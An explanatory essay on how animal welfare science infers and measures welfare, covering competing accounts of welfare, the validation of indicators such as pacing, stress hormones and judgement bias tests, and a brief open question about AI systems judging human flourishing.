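# What animal welfare science teaches about judging flourishing in beings under one's care

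## What welfare is and why it has to be inferred

Welfare is how well a life is going for the being that lives it. Animal welfare science studies the welfare of animals, chiefly those in human care on farms and in zoos, laboratories and homes. No instrument measures welfare directly, so researchers infer it from how an animal behaves, what it chooses, whether it is healthy and how it responds when its surroundings improve. The field grew out of public unease about intensive farming in the 1960s, and its practitioners still disagree about exactly what they are trying to measure.

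A pair of tigers shows how hard it is to infer welfare. In autumn 2020, observers at Rotterdam Zoo watched Emas, a male Sumatran tiger, and Alia, a female, for 165 hours. Meulendijks, Weimar and colleagues (2024), in *Case study*, counted 533 bouts of pacing, which took up 7.6% of the observed time. That is modest for captive tigers. *Reintroduction of Captive Tigers* cites one study in which pacing made up 16% of observations and another in which it filled about 23% of the day. The zoo had no direct concern about the pair's welfare. The pacing hardly changed when the researchers separated the tigers but left them in sight of each other, and it dropped when they blocked the view. It dropped again, to less than half its first-week level, when they put the tigers back together in their original enclosure.

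Tigers may pace because seeing a tiger they cannot reach frustrates them. Miller, Bettinger and Mellen (2008) also reduced pacing by hiding neighbours from view, but in *The reduction of stereotypic pacing in tigers* they list other possible causes, including thwarted hunting, redirected patrolling and the lack of anywhere to hide. Less pacing may not be an improvement either. With the view blocked, the Rotterdam tigers were less active in general than at the start, and according to *Behavior of wild tigers in captivity at the Central Zoo, Nepal*, long rest in captive cats can reflect boredom. To conclude from reduced pacing that the tigers live better, a keeper needs an idea of what it is for a tiger to fare well and some reason to think that pacing tracks it.

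Such questions became a science largely because of *Animal Machines*, a 1964 book by the British campaigner Ruth Harrison that described laying hens in cages and veal calves in crates. The *Observer* newspaper serialised it, and *Animal Welfare Certification Schemes in a Knowledge Society* recounts that the government responded to the pressure by setting up an expert committee with a narrow technical brief. The zoologist Rogers Brambell chaired the committee. In its 1965 report, quoted in *A scientific assessment of welfare* (Duncan, 1973), the committee described welfare as "both the physical and mental wellbeing of the animal" and told assessors to consider scientific evidence about feelings. *A Decade of Progress toward Ending the Intensive Confinement of Farm Animals* records the committee's minimum demand, which was that an animal should have room to turn round, lie down, get up, groom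 and stretch.

In *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology*, Brambell (1967) argued that an animal can grow or lay well and still be suffering, contrary to a common claim at the time. Active people forced into idleness also put on weight, he pointed out, but they would hardly take the gain as a measure of their contentment. He wanted studies of behaviour instead. Within a few years researchers were also running preference tests, in which they offered an animal two or more options and recorded which it took. One of the first, published by B. O. Hughes and A. J. Black in 1973, gave hens a choice of cage floors.

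### Three accounts and one sow

Fraser, Weary and colleagues (1997) sorted what people care about in an animal's life into three categories in *A Scientific Conception of Animal Welfare that Reflects Ethical Concerns*, and most later writers have kept these categories.

On the feelings account, an animal fares well if it feels well. Its feelings, or affect, include both brief emotions and lasting moods, whether pleasant or unpleasant. The poultry scientist Ian Duncan stated this view in its simplest form, writing that "welfare is dependent on what animals feel" and that health is neither necessary nor sufficient for welfare.

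On the functioning account, an animal fares well if its body works, meaning that it is free of disease and injury, grows, and reproduces. Veit (2025) recalls in *Animal consciousness* that many early welfare scientists were vets, who largely equated welfare with health.

The natural-living account is harder to state. An early version required an animal to perform every behaviour in its repertoire. That cannot be right, because piglets huddle when they are cold and give distress calls when they lose their littermates, and nobody should design a pen to provoke these behaviours. Fraser and colleagues proposed a better version, in which a pig's nature includes rules such as "huddle when cold", and a pig lives according to its nature if it can follow those rules when circumstances call for them. Defenders of the account still disagree about why natural behaviour matters. Some value it because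 it is pleasant and keeps animals healthy; others, as *Understanding the multiple conceptions of animal welfare* points out, at least sometimes treat it as good in itself.

The accounts often lead to the same judgment, since a sick animal usually feels bad and cannot do much of what its species normally does. They lead to different judgments about a sow in a gestation stall, a crate where she cannot walk or turn around for most of her pregnancy. In 1997 a scientific committee of the European Union reviewed the research and found that serious welfare problems persist "even in the best stall-housing system". The Union then banned the stalls from 2013. In 2001 a group of Australian scientists reviewed much the same research and concluded that stalls, like group housing, "can meet the welfare requirements of pigs". The American pig industry has used their review to argue that the case against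 stalls has no scientific basis.

Fraser (2003), in *Assessing Animal Welfare at the Farm and Group Level*, compared the two reviews and found both competent and thorough, but the reviewers had started from different ideas of welfare. The Australians assumed that any real threat to welfare must show up in growth, reproduction, injury or health, and on those measures sows in stalls did roughly as well as sows in loose housing. The Europeans counted frustration as bad in itself, whether or not it harmed the sow's health, and held that a sow is worse off if she cannot explore, root in soft ground or handle straw. So stalls are acceptable on the functioning account but not on the other two, and more data on growth rates would not have settled the disagreement.

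Fraser also distinguished between measuring welfare objectively and choosing objectively what to measure, which scientists often confuse. Two observers can agree exactly on the number of wounds on a sow, but the decision to count wounds and leave out signs of frustration, because observers agree on them less readily, is a judgement about what matters. Scientific measures can therefore leave out what the public was asking about. Fraser's example was an imaginary laboratory that measures the quality of bread by protein and minerals, has no test for mould, and concludes that mouldy bread is as good as fresh. Popular ideas of welfare can also be wrong about the animal, as when a boy tucks his pet frog into a warm, dry bed with peppermints.

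Fraser and colleagues traced the cases where an animal's feelings and functioning diverge to mismatches between what evolution has equipped it for and what its surroundings demand. A calf that drinks its milk from a bucket gets enough food but may still have a strong, frustrated urge to suck, because the urge persists after its function has gone. A pig in polluted air may develop lung damage without seeming to mind, because evolution did not equip it to notice the pollution. Captivity produces many such mismatches. In the 1950s the psychologist Harry Harlow raised infant monkeys apart from their mothers, in separate cages, to keep them free of disease. Fraser writes in *Understanding animal welfare* that the monkeys had excellent physical health but sat staring into space, circled their cages and rocked with their heads in their hands.

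This disagreement has since eased. Most welfare scientists now regard health and feelings as parts of one interacting system, and use natural living as a benchmark for judging restrictions, according to *Translating Ethical Principles into Law, Regulations and Workable Animal Welfare Practices*. But an assessor who knows that feelings and bodily functions affect each other still doesn't know how much the calf's frustration counts against its good weight.

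### Can welfare be defined without consciousness?

A further problem with feelings is that an animal might behave as if it felt something while feeling nothing. Marian Stamp Dawkins, an Oxford zoologist who championed the feelings account in the 1980s, now thinks the definition of welfare should not depend on whether animals feel anything. In *The Science of Animal Welfare*, she proposes defining it as "health and animals having what they want". An animal shows what it wants, in her sense, by choosing one option over another and by learning to repeat actions that bring it some things and avoid actions that bring it others. Scientists can study this behaviour without deciding whether a hen feels anything.

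The philosopher Jonathan Birch has given her case its most careful statement and then argued against it. Birch (2022), in *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness?*, finds her best evidence in experiments on people. Researchers show someone an angry face too briefly for the person to notice it, and the person's skin sweats as it does in fear, sometimes more than when the face is plainly visible. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex cannot see a face at all and yet guess better than chance whether it is happy or angry. If fear-like responses can run without felt fear in humans, perhaps they do in animals. From there the argument goes as follows:

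1. A definition of welfare should make it feasible, with present methods, to validate indicators of welfare with high confidence.
2. Scientists have no reliable way at present to tell conscious from unconscious affect in animals.
3. If welfare consists in conscious affect, they therefore cannot validate any indicator with high confidence.
4. So the definition should leave conscious affect out.

Dawkins adds an example that many people find compelling: a bird that repeatedly flies into the bars of its cage. Its welfare is obviously poor, and it seems perverse to wait for an explanation of consciousness before saying so.

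Birch regards the human evidence as only suggestive. An unseen face might still set off a conscious feeling, which then produces the sweating, and in one study patients who could not see the faces did report feelings that matched them. He grants that emotional responses without conscious feeling are plausible enough to be a problem for the field, but he rejects the first premise because of its implications. A paramecium, a single cell without a nervous system, can be healthy or unhealthy and backs away from strong salt, so on Dawkins's definition it has something like welfare. Yet ignoring its interests is either not wrong or far less wrong than ignoring those of a creature that feels. Governments also ask welfare scientists whether to ban boiling crabs and lobsters alive, and they want to know whether the animals suffer. Birch considers splitting the concept into "functional welfare" and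 "experienced welfare" but advises against it, because he fears researchers would concentrate on the functional kind and come to presume that it tracked the other.

Dawkins and Birch are largely addressing different questions, and both have a point. Dawkins is right about the state of the tools, and Birch is right about why anyone wanted them. To study a hen or a pig, the two would probably run many of the same experiments but disagree about how much the results show. Most of the difficulty disappears with people because, as Birch notes, their reports are good evidence of what they experience.

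### More than the absence of suffering

For decades, animal welfare science mainly studied pain, fear and distress. That was a sensible place to start, but it left open what a good life would contain once the suffering had stopped. Twenty scholars from a European research network addressed that question through a survey, two days of discussion and a vote. Their 2025 paper, *A consensus on the definition of positive animal welfare* (Rault, Bateson and colleagues), defines positive welfare as "the animal flourishing through the experience of predominantly positive mental states", which allows for some bad moments, and adds that the animal should also be developing competence and resilience. Competence means the skills and capacities an animal builds by exploring, playing and making decisions. Resilience is its capacity to keep or regain healthy functioning when something disturbs it, and the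 scholars warn farmers against using an animal's resilience as an excuse for hurting it.

The change of aim alters practical recommendations. Pigs in barren pens bite one another's tails, and 20 grams of straw per pig per day reduces the biting. If the goal is to prevent injury, 20 grams may be enough. But the time pigs spent rooting in straw and handling it kept increasing as researchers gave them more, up to about 250 grams a day. The European Food Safety Authority recommends 3 square metres of indoor space per dairy calf to avoid problems with resting, and 20 square metres to allow the full expression of play. Rault and colleagues argue that treating a lame animal, however important, removes something bad but does not produce positive welfare.

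Nobody can yet measure flourishing in an animal, and the group concedes that the concept lacks a clear scientific formulation even for humans. All its members worked at European institutions, and they expect that people from other cultures and occupations might have chosen differently. The straw figures also depend on inferring that pigs need to root from the fact that they keep doing it.

### Measuring a hidden target

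Whatever welfare consists in, anyone assessing it on a particular farm must use an indicator, something observable that stands in for it. Input measures record likely causes of welfare, such as space, food, company or the grams of straw in a pen. Animal-based measures record likely effects in the animal, such as its behaviour (including hours of rooting), hormones or injuries (including bitten tails).

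Input measures are easy to check and to write into law, but two animals can receive the same space and fare differently in it. Rault and colleagues therefore hold that animal-based measures are closer to the animal's actual state, though they allow that an input measure can predict welfare when it is strongly linked to animal-based measures. The Swedish scientist Ragnar Tauson and his co-workers established such links by examining hens in cages of different designs. They found that steep floors were associated with foot lesions, and deep, high-set feed troughs with neck lesions. Their results became the basis of Swedish and later European rules on cage design, so inspectors can now measure a trough to check for a known risk to hens' necks.

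Animal-based measures can record a neck lesion directly, but they bring an assessor only a step closer to contentment, which can't be seen. A scientist who doubts a thermometer can test it against a better one. Paul, Browne and colleagues compared several welfare indicators in laying hens, and in *Assessing animal welfare* they observe that every measure of preference or affect is open to error and that arguably "no pure 'ground truth' is practically available". Researchers can only test indicators against one another and against conditions they have good reason to think pleasant or unpleasant. Even a perfect gauge of a hen's feelings would not settle the disagreement about accounts of welfare, because it would not tell an assessor how to weigh those feelings against the hen's freedom from parasites.

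### Flourishing in people, and the question about AI

Brambell thought that human feelings also have to be inferred. "We cannot measure the feeling of another person however well we know them", he told his audience in 1967. Instead, we judge by analogy with ourselves, from how the person looks and behaves and from what they tell us. We can judge animals in the same way, except that they can't tell us how they feel.

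For a person, flourishing means doing well across a whole life, and most accounts of it include more than feeling good. Williams, in *From human wellbeing to animal welfare*, divides human wellbeing into hedonic, eudaimonic and social parts, which are roughly pleasant experience, a life of purpose and growth, and good relationships. Psychologists usually add life satisfaction, a person's own judgment of how their life is going. In people, as in animals, one part can be present without the others. Someone may be cheerful but aimless, or worn out by work or by a child they would not give up. Life satisfaction has no obvious counterpart in a tiger, since it requires judging one's life as a whole by one's own standards.

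An AI system that talks with the same person for months is in a position somewhat like the keeper's. It has a record of the person's behaviour and choices, it affects the conditions it would be judging, and it cannot directly observe how the person's life is going. Developers and researchers have begun to build measures of flourishing for such systems. Unlike the tiger, the person can say how they feel, explain why they live as they do, reject the system's judgement and change course. Which methods and warnings from animal welfare science apply to such a system, and which fail because the person can respond to its judgements?

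## How a welfare indicator is tested

People who try to score an animal's welfare can disagree even about whether its life is good or bad. In *Assessing Measures of Animal Welfare*, the philosopher Heather Browning compares several such attempts. One gives chickens raised for meat a score of +3, meaning a life with more pleasant than unpleasant experience, and another gives them −6. At least one of these scores must be wrong, but we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

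Browning calls a measure valid if it responds to the state researchers want to measure and not to some other state. It is accurate if its values are close to the true ones. Someone who guesses the outdoor temperature from how warm they feel is using a valid measure, since temperature affects how warm they feel, but the guess may be off by five degrees.

Validity is the main difficulty with welfare indicators. An ecologist who uses a few species to estimate a forest's biodiversity can check the estimate with a fuller count in some places. Nobody can check a tiger's pacing against its frustration in this way, because observers know of the frustration only through the pacing and other outward signs. In *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*, Browning (2023) calls something that can't be measured directly a "hidden target" and describes four steps for testing indicators of it.

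### Four steps and a herd of goats

The method tests input measures (causes) and animal-based measures (effects) against each other. Browning illustrates it with an experiment on goats that Elodie Briefer and two co-authors published in 2015.

1. Start from a plausible assumption about one indicator. The experimenters assumed that goats fare better when they can eat or have other goats around them, and worse when they are alone or can see food but not reach it.
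2. Look for matching changes in an indicator of the other causal type. Food and company are causes, so the experimenters looked for effects, such as changes in the goats' ear positions, calls and heart rates.
3. Repeat the test with a different assumption. Lack of food and lack of company are different kinds of trouble, so a sign that changes with both is unlikely to be a sign of hunger alone.
4. Use the indicators that pass to test others. The goat experimenters did not take this step, but a later team could use the signs that had passed to compare two designs of pen.

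The starting assumption needs support from outside the experiment, such as the knowledge that goats live in groups and call to one another in distress. Similarly, knowing how tamarins evolved makes it reasonable to assume that a hawk overhead is bad for them.

Browning pairs a cause with an effect because two effects cannot validate each other at this stage. Suppose isolation makes a goat both flatten its ears and bleat. The two signs will occur together, but holding the goat's ears flat will not make it bleat. To change both signs, an experimenter has to change the goat's circumstances, which requires a further assumption about which circumstances are bad. Researchers can also use an effect they already trust to assess possible causes. If they trust heart rate as a sign of distress in sheep, they can compare handling by people with handling by a machine to find out which is worse for the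 sheep.

Welfare scientists have often stopped after the first two steps. They expose animals to something they presume to be stressful, record what changes, and then treat those changes as signs of stress. If the presumption was wrong, the mistake carries over to every later study that relies on those signs. Drawing on the philosopher William Wimsatt, Browning points out that the chance of error grows with each step in a chain of reasoning. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 59%.

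Parallel tests reduce the risk of accepting a worthless indicator, provided their errors are independent. Suppose three tests each have a one-in-five chance of passing such an indicator. All three will pass it less than 1% of the time if they go wrong for unrelated reasons, but if they go wrong for the same reason, they will pass it one time in five, as often as a single test would.

The number of tests matters less than whether they share a doubtful assumption. Tests of heart rate might share one, because a goat on its own and a goat staring at food it cannot reach may both be more excited than a goat eating quietly in company. If so, heart rate would pass both tests even if it were only a sign of excitement. To rule that out, an experimenter needs a pleasant situation that excites the goats just as much.

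A sceptic can object that these tests only compare one proxy with another. Browning has two replies. First, when changes in food and changes in company both alter the same indicator, and nothing else plausibly connects them, the best explanation is a change in how the goat feels. Second, even someone who rejects that inference can rank the indicators, because if any of them track feelings, those that have passed more and better tests are more likely to. The first reply depends on how thoroughly researchers have looked for rival explanations, such as excitement. The second is more secure, but it doesn't show that even the top-ranked indicator tracks feelings.

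### Five tests and their assumptions

Georgia Mason, who studies captive animals at the University of Guelph in Canada, and Michael Mendl of the University of Bristol have collected five tests that apply the same idea. *Assessing the Validity of Abnormal Repetitive Behaviours* (Mason and Kitchenham, 2025) describes the tests and the assumptions each one requires.

| Test | What researchers check | What they assume |
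|---|---|---|
| Human self-report | Whether the sign changes with the feelings that people report | The sign has the same biological link to feeling in people and in the animal |
| Rewards and punishers | Whether the sign changes when animals meet things they will work to get or to avoid | Animals feel relatively good around the things they seek and relatively bad around the things they avoid |
| Threats to ancestral fitness | Whether the sign changes in situations that would have helped or harmed the survival and reproduction of the animal's ancestors | Animals evolved to feel bad in situations that harmed their ancestors' fitness |
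| Mood-altering drugs | Whether the sign changes when animals receive drugs that raise or lower mood | The drug affects the animal's mood in the expected way |
| Agreement with validated indicators | Whether the sign varies with indicators that have already passed in the same species | Those indicators really are valid |

Human self-report has weaknesses, but people can say whether they feel bad and how bad. The risk is that similar behaviour may have different causes in people and pigs. Researchers who use the other tests study the species they are interested in, although those who give drugs often still rely on how the drugs affect people.

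The test with rewards and punishers uses the animals' own behaviour to determine what is good or bad for them. It suits brief emotions better than lasting moods, and for some harms, such as losing a mother's care too early, researchers have not established whether a young animal will work to avoid them. The evolutionary test can be used in such cases. An infant without a mother would have been in great danger, so it is reasonable to expect that infants evolved to feel bad without one. This reasoning holds only for dangers that the animal's ancestors faced, not for newer ones such as polluted air, and it is less secure for breeds that domestication has changed a great deal.

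A researcher can use drugs to try to alter an animal's mood without changing its surroundings. If the indicator then changes, mood is more likely to be a cause of it and not just a correlate. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed taking drugs that people say make them more joyful or sadder, giving them to other animals with similar brains, and seeing whether the animals' play and calls change.

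Because the tests rest on different assumptions, passing several of them is stronger evidence than passing one many times. Mason and Kitchenham apply all five to repetitive behaviour such as pacing, and judge it a good sign of lasting bad moods but a poor one of passing emotions. Any indicator needs a timescale like this, because it may work on one and fail on another. Mason and Kitchenham define emotions as states that usually last seconds or minutes, and moods as states that last hours or days, sometimes weeks. Bad experience that accumulates over much longer periods can leave different traces, including shrinkage of the hippocampus, a part of the brain.

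### Stress hormones

When an animal faces a challenge, its adrenal glands release cortisol or, in rats and chickens, the closely related hormone corticosterone. Researchers can measure these hormones in blood, saliva or dung. Levels generally rise when something frightens or restrains the animal, so the hormones pass as welfare indicators in tests that use only unpleasant events.

Stress hormones do less well as indicators when the events are pleasant. Mason and Mendl (1993), in *Why is There no Simple Way of Measuring Animal Welfare?*, warn that neutral and even pleasant events can set off some of the responses that scientists use to assess welfare. They cite Walker and colleagues (1992), who found that suckling persistently stimulates the adrenal system of rats, and a study of corticosterone in male rats during sex. These hormones track arousal, meaning how strongly something has roused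 the animal, better than whether the animal likes it. *Judgment Bias Responses in Domestic Dog Puppies at 60 Days of Age* (2026) makes a similar point about spontaneous responses in general, which largely reflect how intense an emotion is rather than whether it is pleasant. In Browning's scheme, stress hormones pass the second step but can fail the third, when the experimenter replaces a frightening event with an exciting and welcome one.

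Low readings can mislead as well. Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020) cite evidence in *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias* that norepinephrine, another chemical messenger in the stress response, goes up in short-lived bad states and down in chronic ones. An animal that has been miserable for months might therefore have less of it than a contented animal. Mason and Mendl add that a stress response depends on the kind of event, how long it lasts, whether the animal feels in control, and when the researcher takes the sample. Responses also vary between individuals, and may vary in the same individual from one year to the next.

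A hormone reading is most useful when other evidence has already shown that an event is unpleasant. If sheep dislike two ways of being moved, and their cortisol rises more with one than the other, that is some reason to think that one is worse.

### Judgement bias tests

Anxious and depressed people tend to expect bad outcomes and to interpret ambiguous events unfavourably. Researchers reasoned that if other animals do the same, an animal's response to an ambiguous cue could indicate whether its mood is pleasant or unpleasant.

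The first experiment of this kind appeared in 2004. Rats learned that after one tone they could press a lever for a food pellet, and that after a tone of another pitch they had to leave the lever alone to avoid 30 seconds of white noise. Some of the rats then moved to unpredictable housing. Up to twice a day, at random times, their cage might be tilted, their bedding made damp, a strange rat put in with them, or day and night reversed. The others lived as before. After nine days the researchers began to play tones pitched between the two familiar ones, with no food or noise afterward, and recorded whether and how quickly the rats pressed the lever.

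The rats in unpredictable housing were slower to press the lever after the food tone and the ambiguous tones closest to it, and they tended to press less often. They seemed to expect food less, though they showed no sign of expecting the noise more. Poor appetite or low energy probably doesn't explain this, because the two groups did not differ in how fast they ate pellets, how much sugar solution they drank or how active they were. But the experiment was very small, as the reported statistics imply nine rats.

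Many researchers have since used the design. *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) pooled 459 comparisons from 71 studies of 22 species, from bees to monkeys. In each comparison, one group of animals had received better treatment than the other. The paper reports the difference in their responses as Hedges' *g*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a correction for small samples. A positive *g* means that the better-treated animals responded more "optimistically".

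The average effect was small, at 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.37. If responses follow a bell curve, an animal picked at random from the better-treated group would respond more optimistically than one from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An experiment would need nearly 400 animals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size.

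The figure rose to about 0.6, or a 66% chance, when Lagisz and colleagues kept only the cue at which each pair of groups differed most in the expected direction. They looked at single cues because a tone close to a familiar one may not be ambiguous, and an animal that dreads the penalty may hold back at every tone except the safest. But choosing the largest difference after seeing the results also favors differences due to chance, so 0.6 is probably too high. The estimate at the midpoint cue, which was not chosen this way, was 0.25.

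Results also varied far more than sampling error would explain, and the experimental features that Lagisz and colleagues examined accounted for little of the variation. The type of task may matter. The average effect was 0.43 when animals had to choose between two active responses, but 0.15 when they could either respond or do nothing, as in the original rat experiment. Doing nothing is hard to interpret, since an animal that fails to press a lever may simply not have been paying attention.

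To decide which treatment was "better", Lagisz and colleagues relied first on what the original experimenters had predicted, and otherwise on whether animals avoid the treatment or on earlier evidence about its effects. A weak average effect may therefore mean that the test is insensitive or that the treatments never changed the animals' mood, and the average alone cannot show which.

Drug experiments rest on a different assumption, so they provide a partly independent check. Neville and colleagues pooled 557 comparisons from 20 articles, most of them on rats. The average effect was 0.24, but the confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.53, so the drugs may have had no overall effect. The average was 0.39 or 0.46 at the ambiguous cue with the largest effect, depending on how the researchers selected that cue.

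One group of drugs, including the antidepressant reboxetine, made the animals more "pessimistic", the opposite of what was predicted. These drugs act on the adrenergic system, which uses norepinephrine. Excluding them raised the overall average to 0.40, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.74. Neville and colleagues had grounds for doing this, since evidence about the drugs' effects on mood is conflicting and their known side effects include depression and anxiety. But they decided to exclude them after seeing the results, which makes the higher average weaker evidence for the test. They also warn that the drugs may have changed the animals' choices without changing their feelings.

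Neville and colleagues report that responses in a human version of the task correlate with how anxious people say they are. But according to *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* (2026), nobody has validated that version in patients with depression.

Some results do not fit the theory. In one experiment, rats that had just received many sugar pellets took fewer risks than rats that had just received many puffs of air, although the sugar should have put them in a better mood. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023) proposes one rival explanation, that a treatment shifts the curve relating an animal's responses to the whole range of cues.

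*Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* (Gazzano, Ciurli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies and concluded that the test is not yet fit for use in the field. In 28 of the studies, dogs learned that one location was good and another was not, and researchers usually timed how quickly the dogs approached places in between. Some treatments had clear effects, and the hormone oxytocin had a very large one, with a standardised difference of 2.16. But in a study of 16 Labradors, spatial learning ability accounted for 56% of the variation in approach times, so a dog that approaches slowly may be a slow learner rather than in a low mood. The same dog also often got different results when tested again, and the test agreed only partly with other welfare indicators.

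*Zoo Animal Welfare Assessment* (2023) suggests using judgement bias tests more narrowly, to validate other measures that keepers can take more easily. This is Browning's fourth step, and it carries the risk she identifies, because any fault in the test would pass into the easier measures.

### False nulls and false leads

A valid indicator can still mislead about a particular animal. In a false null, the indicator shows no problem although welfare is poor. Mason and Kitchenham give the example of pigs tethered in stalls, some of which never develop repetitive behaviour even though they struggle hard to escape at first and have high heart rates later on. In a false lead, the indicator shows a problem or change in welfare that isn't there, as when someone mistakes a nursing rat's adrenal activity for distress.

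An invented example shows how much each error matters. Suppose that 30% of the animals on a group of farms fare badly, and that a sign appears in 40% of those animals and in 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 animals, 180 of the 300 that fare badly would lack the sign, and 70 of the other 700 would show it.

| | Sign present | Sign absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares badly | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Does not fare badly | 70 | 630 | 700 |
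| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Of the 190 animals with the sign, 120 fare badly, so seeing the sign raises the chance of poor welfare from 30% to about 63%. Of the 810 without it, 180 fare badly, so not seeing it lowers the chance only to about 22%. Seeing the sign changes the estimate more because animals that fare badly are four times as likely as the others to show it, but two-thirds as likely to lack it. An inspector who passed every animal without the sign would miss 180 of the 300 that fare badly.

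Where welfare is generally good, an animal that shows the same sign is less likely to be faring badly. If only 5% of the animals fared badly, one that showed the sign would have about a 17% chance of being among them, so most of the animals that showed it would be false positives.

A second sign with the same error rates helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first sign's. On the original farms, if the two signs appear independently both among animals that fare badly and among the rest, an animal that shows neither has a 16% chance of poor welfare. If the signs always appear in the same animals, for instance because both depend on the animal being active, the chance stays at 22%.

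## Repetitive abnormal behaviour as evidence

Some captive animals perform abnormal repetitive behaviours, which seem functionless or harmful. Zoo tigers may pace along a fence until they wear a path. Sows in stalls chew on nothing until their saliva froths, elephants sway from side to side, and laboratory mice run in circles or turn backflips. Parrots pluck out their own feathers, and some rhesus monkeys bite themselves. The best-known group is stereotypic behaviours such as pacing, traditionally defined as repeated, unvarying and without obvious purpose. Mason and Latham estimated in *Can't stop, won't stop* (2004) that more than 85 million farm, laboratory and zoo animals perform stereotypic behaviours.

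An observer can count most of these behaviours with a simple rule. *Recommendations for Abnormal Behaviour Ethograms in Monkey Research* defines pacing in rhesus monkeys as walking back and forth or in a circle at least three times, or for five seconds or more. Deciding what makes a behaviour abnormal is harder. An animal in a small square cage has few ways to walk around it, so an unvarying path may be due more to the cage than to the animal. The criterion "without obvious purpose" is also unreliable, since some horses will work for the chance to crib-bite (grip a fixed object with their teeth).

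Disgust can also mislead observers. Some captive chimpanzees eat faeces, and Mason and Kitchenham conclude that this is probably a natural behaviour, though observers have taken it for a symptom of poor welfare. Surveys of dozens of chimpanzees in zoos and sanctuaries found the behaviour more often in those raised by their mothers than in those raised by people, and more often in those from larger groups. Chimpanzees that do it are also more sociable and more likely to mate, and wild chimpanzees do it too. Mason and Kitchenham quote researchers who warned that human distaste "may cloud our interpretation of its meaning".

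### Frustration and altered brain circuits

Poor surroundings can produce repetitive behaviour by two routes, and both may operate in the same animal.

Repetitive abnormal behaviour can develop from frustrated motivation, when an animal has a strong urge to do something that its surroundings prevent. It may go through the movements anyway, perform only the first part of them, try to escape, or do something that seems irrelevant, such as grooming. It then repeats what it did, perhaps because this brings some relief, and the behaviour becomes routine. Piglets weaned too early nose one another's bellies with the movements they would use to massage their mother's udder. Male mink scrabble at the partition separating them from a male neighbour, and do so less when the neighbour is gone. In such cases, the form of the behaviour is a clue to what is wrong. Because these behaviours can stem from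 different urges, a remedy for one may not reduce another. A running wheel, for example, reduces pacing in mink but not scrabbling.

The other route involves the brain circuits that select behaviour. Loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, help an animal start one action and hold back others. Growing up in a barren cage or in isolation can change how these circuits develop, and stress can change how they work. The animal then has trouble suppressing an action or switching to a new one.

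Whether a stressed animal develops repetitive behaviour depends partly on its brain. When researchers restricted the food of two strains of laboratory mice, DBA mice began to climb repetitively on the cage lid, while C57 mice lost just as much weight but hardly climbed. Under stress, the front of the cortex reduces the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the basal ganglia, and it does this less in DBA mice than in C57 mice. Changes to these circuits need not involve bad feelings. Rats and mice will give themselves stimulant drugs such as cocaine, which act on the same dopamine system, and while drugged they lick, gnaw and sniff repetitively.

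### Comparing pens and comparing animals

Mason and Latham tallied the results of earlier studies that measured stereotypic behaviour alongside other signs of welfare. In 196 comparisons between differently treated groups of animals, one treatment produced more of the behaviour than the other. In about 68% of these comparisons, that treatment also produced other signs of poor welfare.

Mason and Latham then looked at 90 accounts of differences between individuals in the same conditions, or of changes in one individual while it performed the behaviour. The pattern reversed in these accounts, with more of the behaviour linked to better welfare in 54 (60%), to worse welfare in 20, and no apparent link in 16.

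Both results can be true because bad conditions can cause the behaviour while the animals that suffer most in those conditions respond in other ways. Suppose a farm keeps 100 sows in stalls and 100 in straw pens, and we could score each sow's welfare from 0 to 10.

| | Sows that bite the bars | Sows that do not | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 60 sows, average welfare 3 | 40 sows, average welfare 2 | 2.6 |
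| Straw pens | 5 sows, average welfare 7 | 95 sows, average welfare 7 | 7.0 |
| Whole farm | 65 sows, average welfare 3.3 | 135 sows, average welfare 5.5 | 4.8 |

An inspector who compared the two kinds of housing would see far more bar-biting in the stalls and rightly conclude that stalls are worse. But if the inspector had room to move only 60 sows out of the stalls and chose the bar-biters, the 40 worst-off animals on the farm would stay behind.

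The counts are crude because Mason and Latham weighted small and large experiments equally, did not calculate effect sizes, and did not separate results by species or type of treatment. Still, the contrast between the two patterns is too large for a few odd studies to explain, and similar findings have accumulated since.

### Six rules of thumb

Two decades later, Mason and Kitchenham reviewed the wider group of abnormal repetitive behaviours with the five validation tests described earlier. They condensed their conclusions into six rules of thumb for people who assess welfare:

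1. If conditions after birth cause animals to develop these behaviours, infer that the conditions also cause lasting bad moods, mood disorders or an accumulation of bad experience. The more common and time-consuming the behaviour, the worse or longer-lasting the bad experience is likely to be.
2. Do not treat the start and end of a bout as the start and end of an unpleasant emotion.
3. Allow that the behaviour may help an animal cope a little, but do not conclude that its welfare is therefore good. Because of this possible benefit, do not use the behaviour to rank animals that live in the same conditions.
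4. Do not take a lack of the behaviour, or a failure to increase, as proof that animals fare well. Look for inactivity, and use other indicators of long-term bad feeling.
5. Do not use the behaviour to compare individuals, families, strains or species, or animals that differ in their drug treatment or their experience before birth. Their brains may differ in how prone they are to repetition for reasons unrelated to how they feel.
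6. Measure how active the animals are in general, and correct for it.

Mason and Kitchenham present the rules as hypotheses that still need testing. Their review grew out of a collection of papers that Mason began in 1988 and was not systematic. It is much stronger on elephants, mink, mice and rhesus monkeys than on poultry, fish or horses. Mason also co-wrote the 2004 count, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

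### Lasting moods and passing emotions

The best evidence for the first rule is that the behaviour often increases with the amount of hardship. Hens pace more when they get less food and when the restriction lasts longer. Sows that lived alone did four to five times as much bar-biting and empty chewing by their fourth litter as by their first, while sows in groups did little throughout. Among research chimpanzees, those that had left their mothers youngest showed the most abnormal behaviour as adults. Zoo elephants sway and bob their heads more if they spend more time alone or have been transferred more often.

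The effects of some drugs suggest that pacing is related to mood. Benzodiazepines, which reduce anxiety in people, also reduced pacing in hungry hens, and prevented it when given before the hens had started to pace. The antidepressant fluoxetine has reduced pacing in several species of bear. But similar antidepressants often fail to stop parrots from plucking their feathers, and drugs seem to work less well on behaviour that an animal has performed for a long time. Nobody knows whether the drugs fail in these cases because they do not improve the animal's mood or because mood no longer causes the behaviour.

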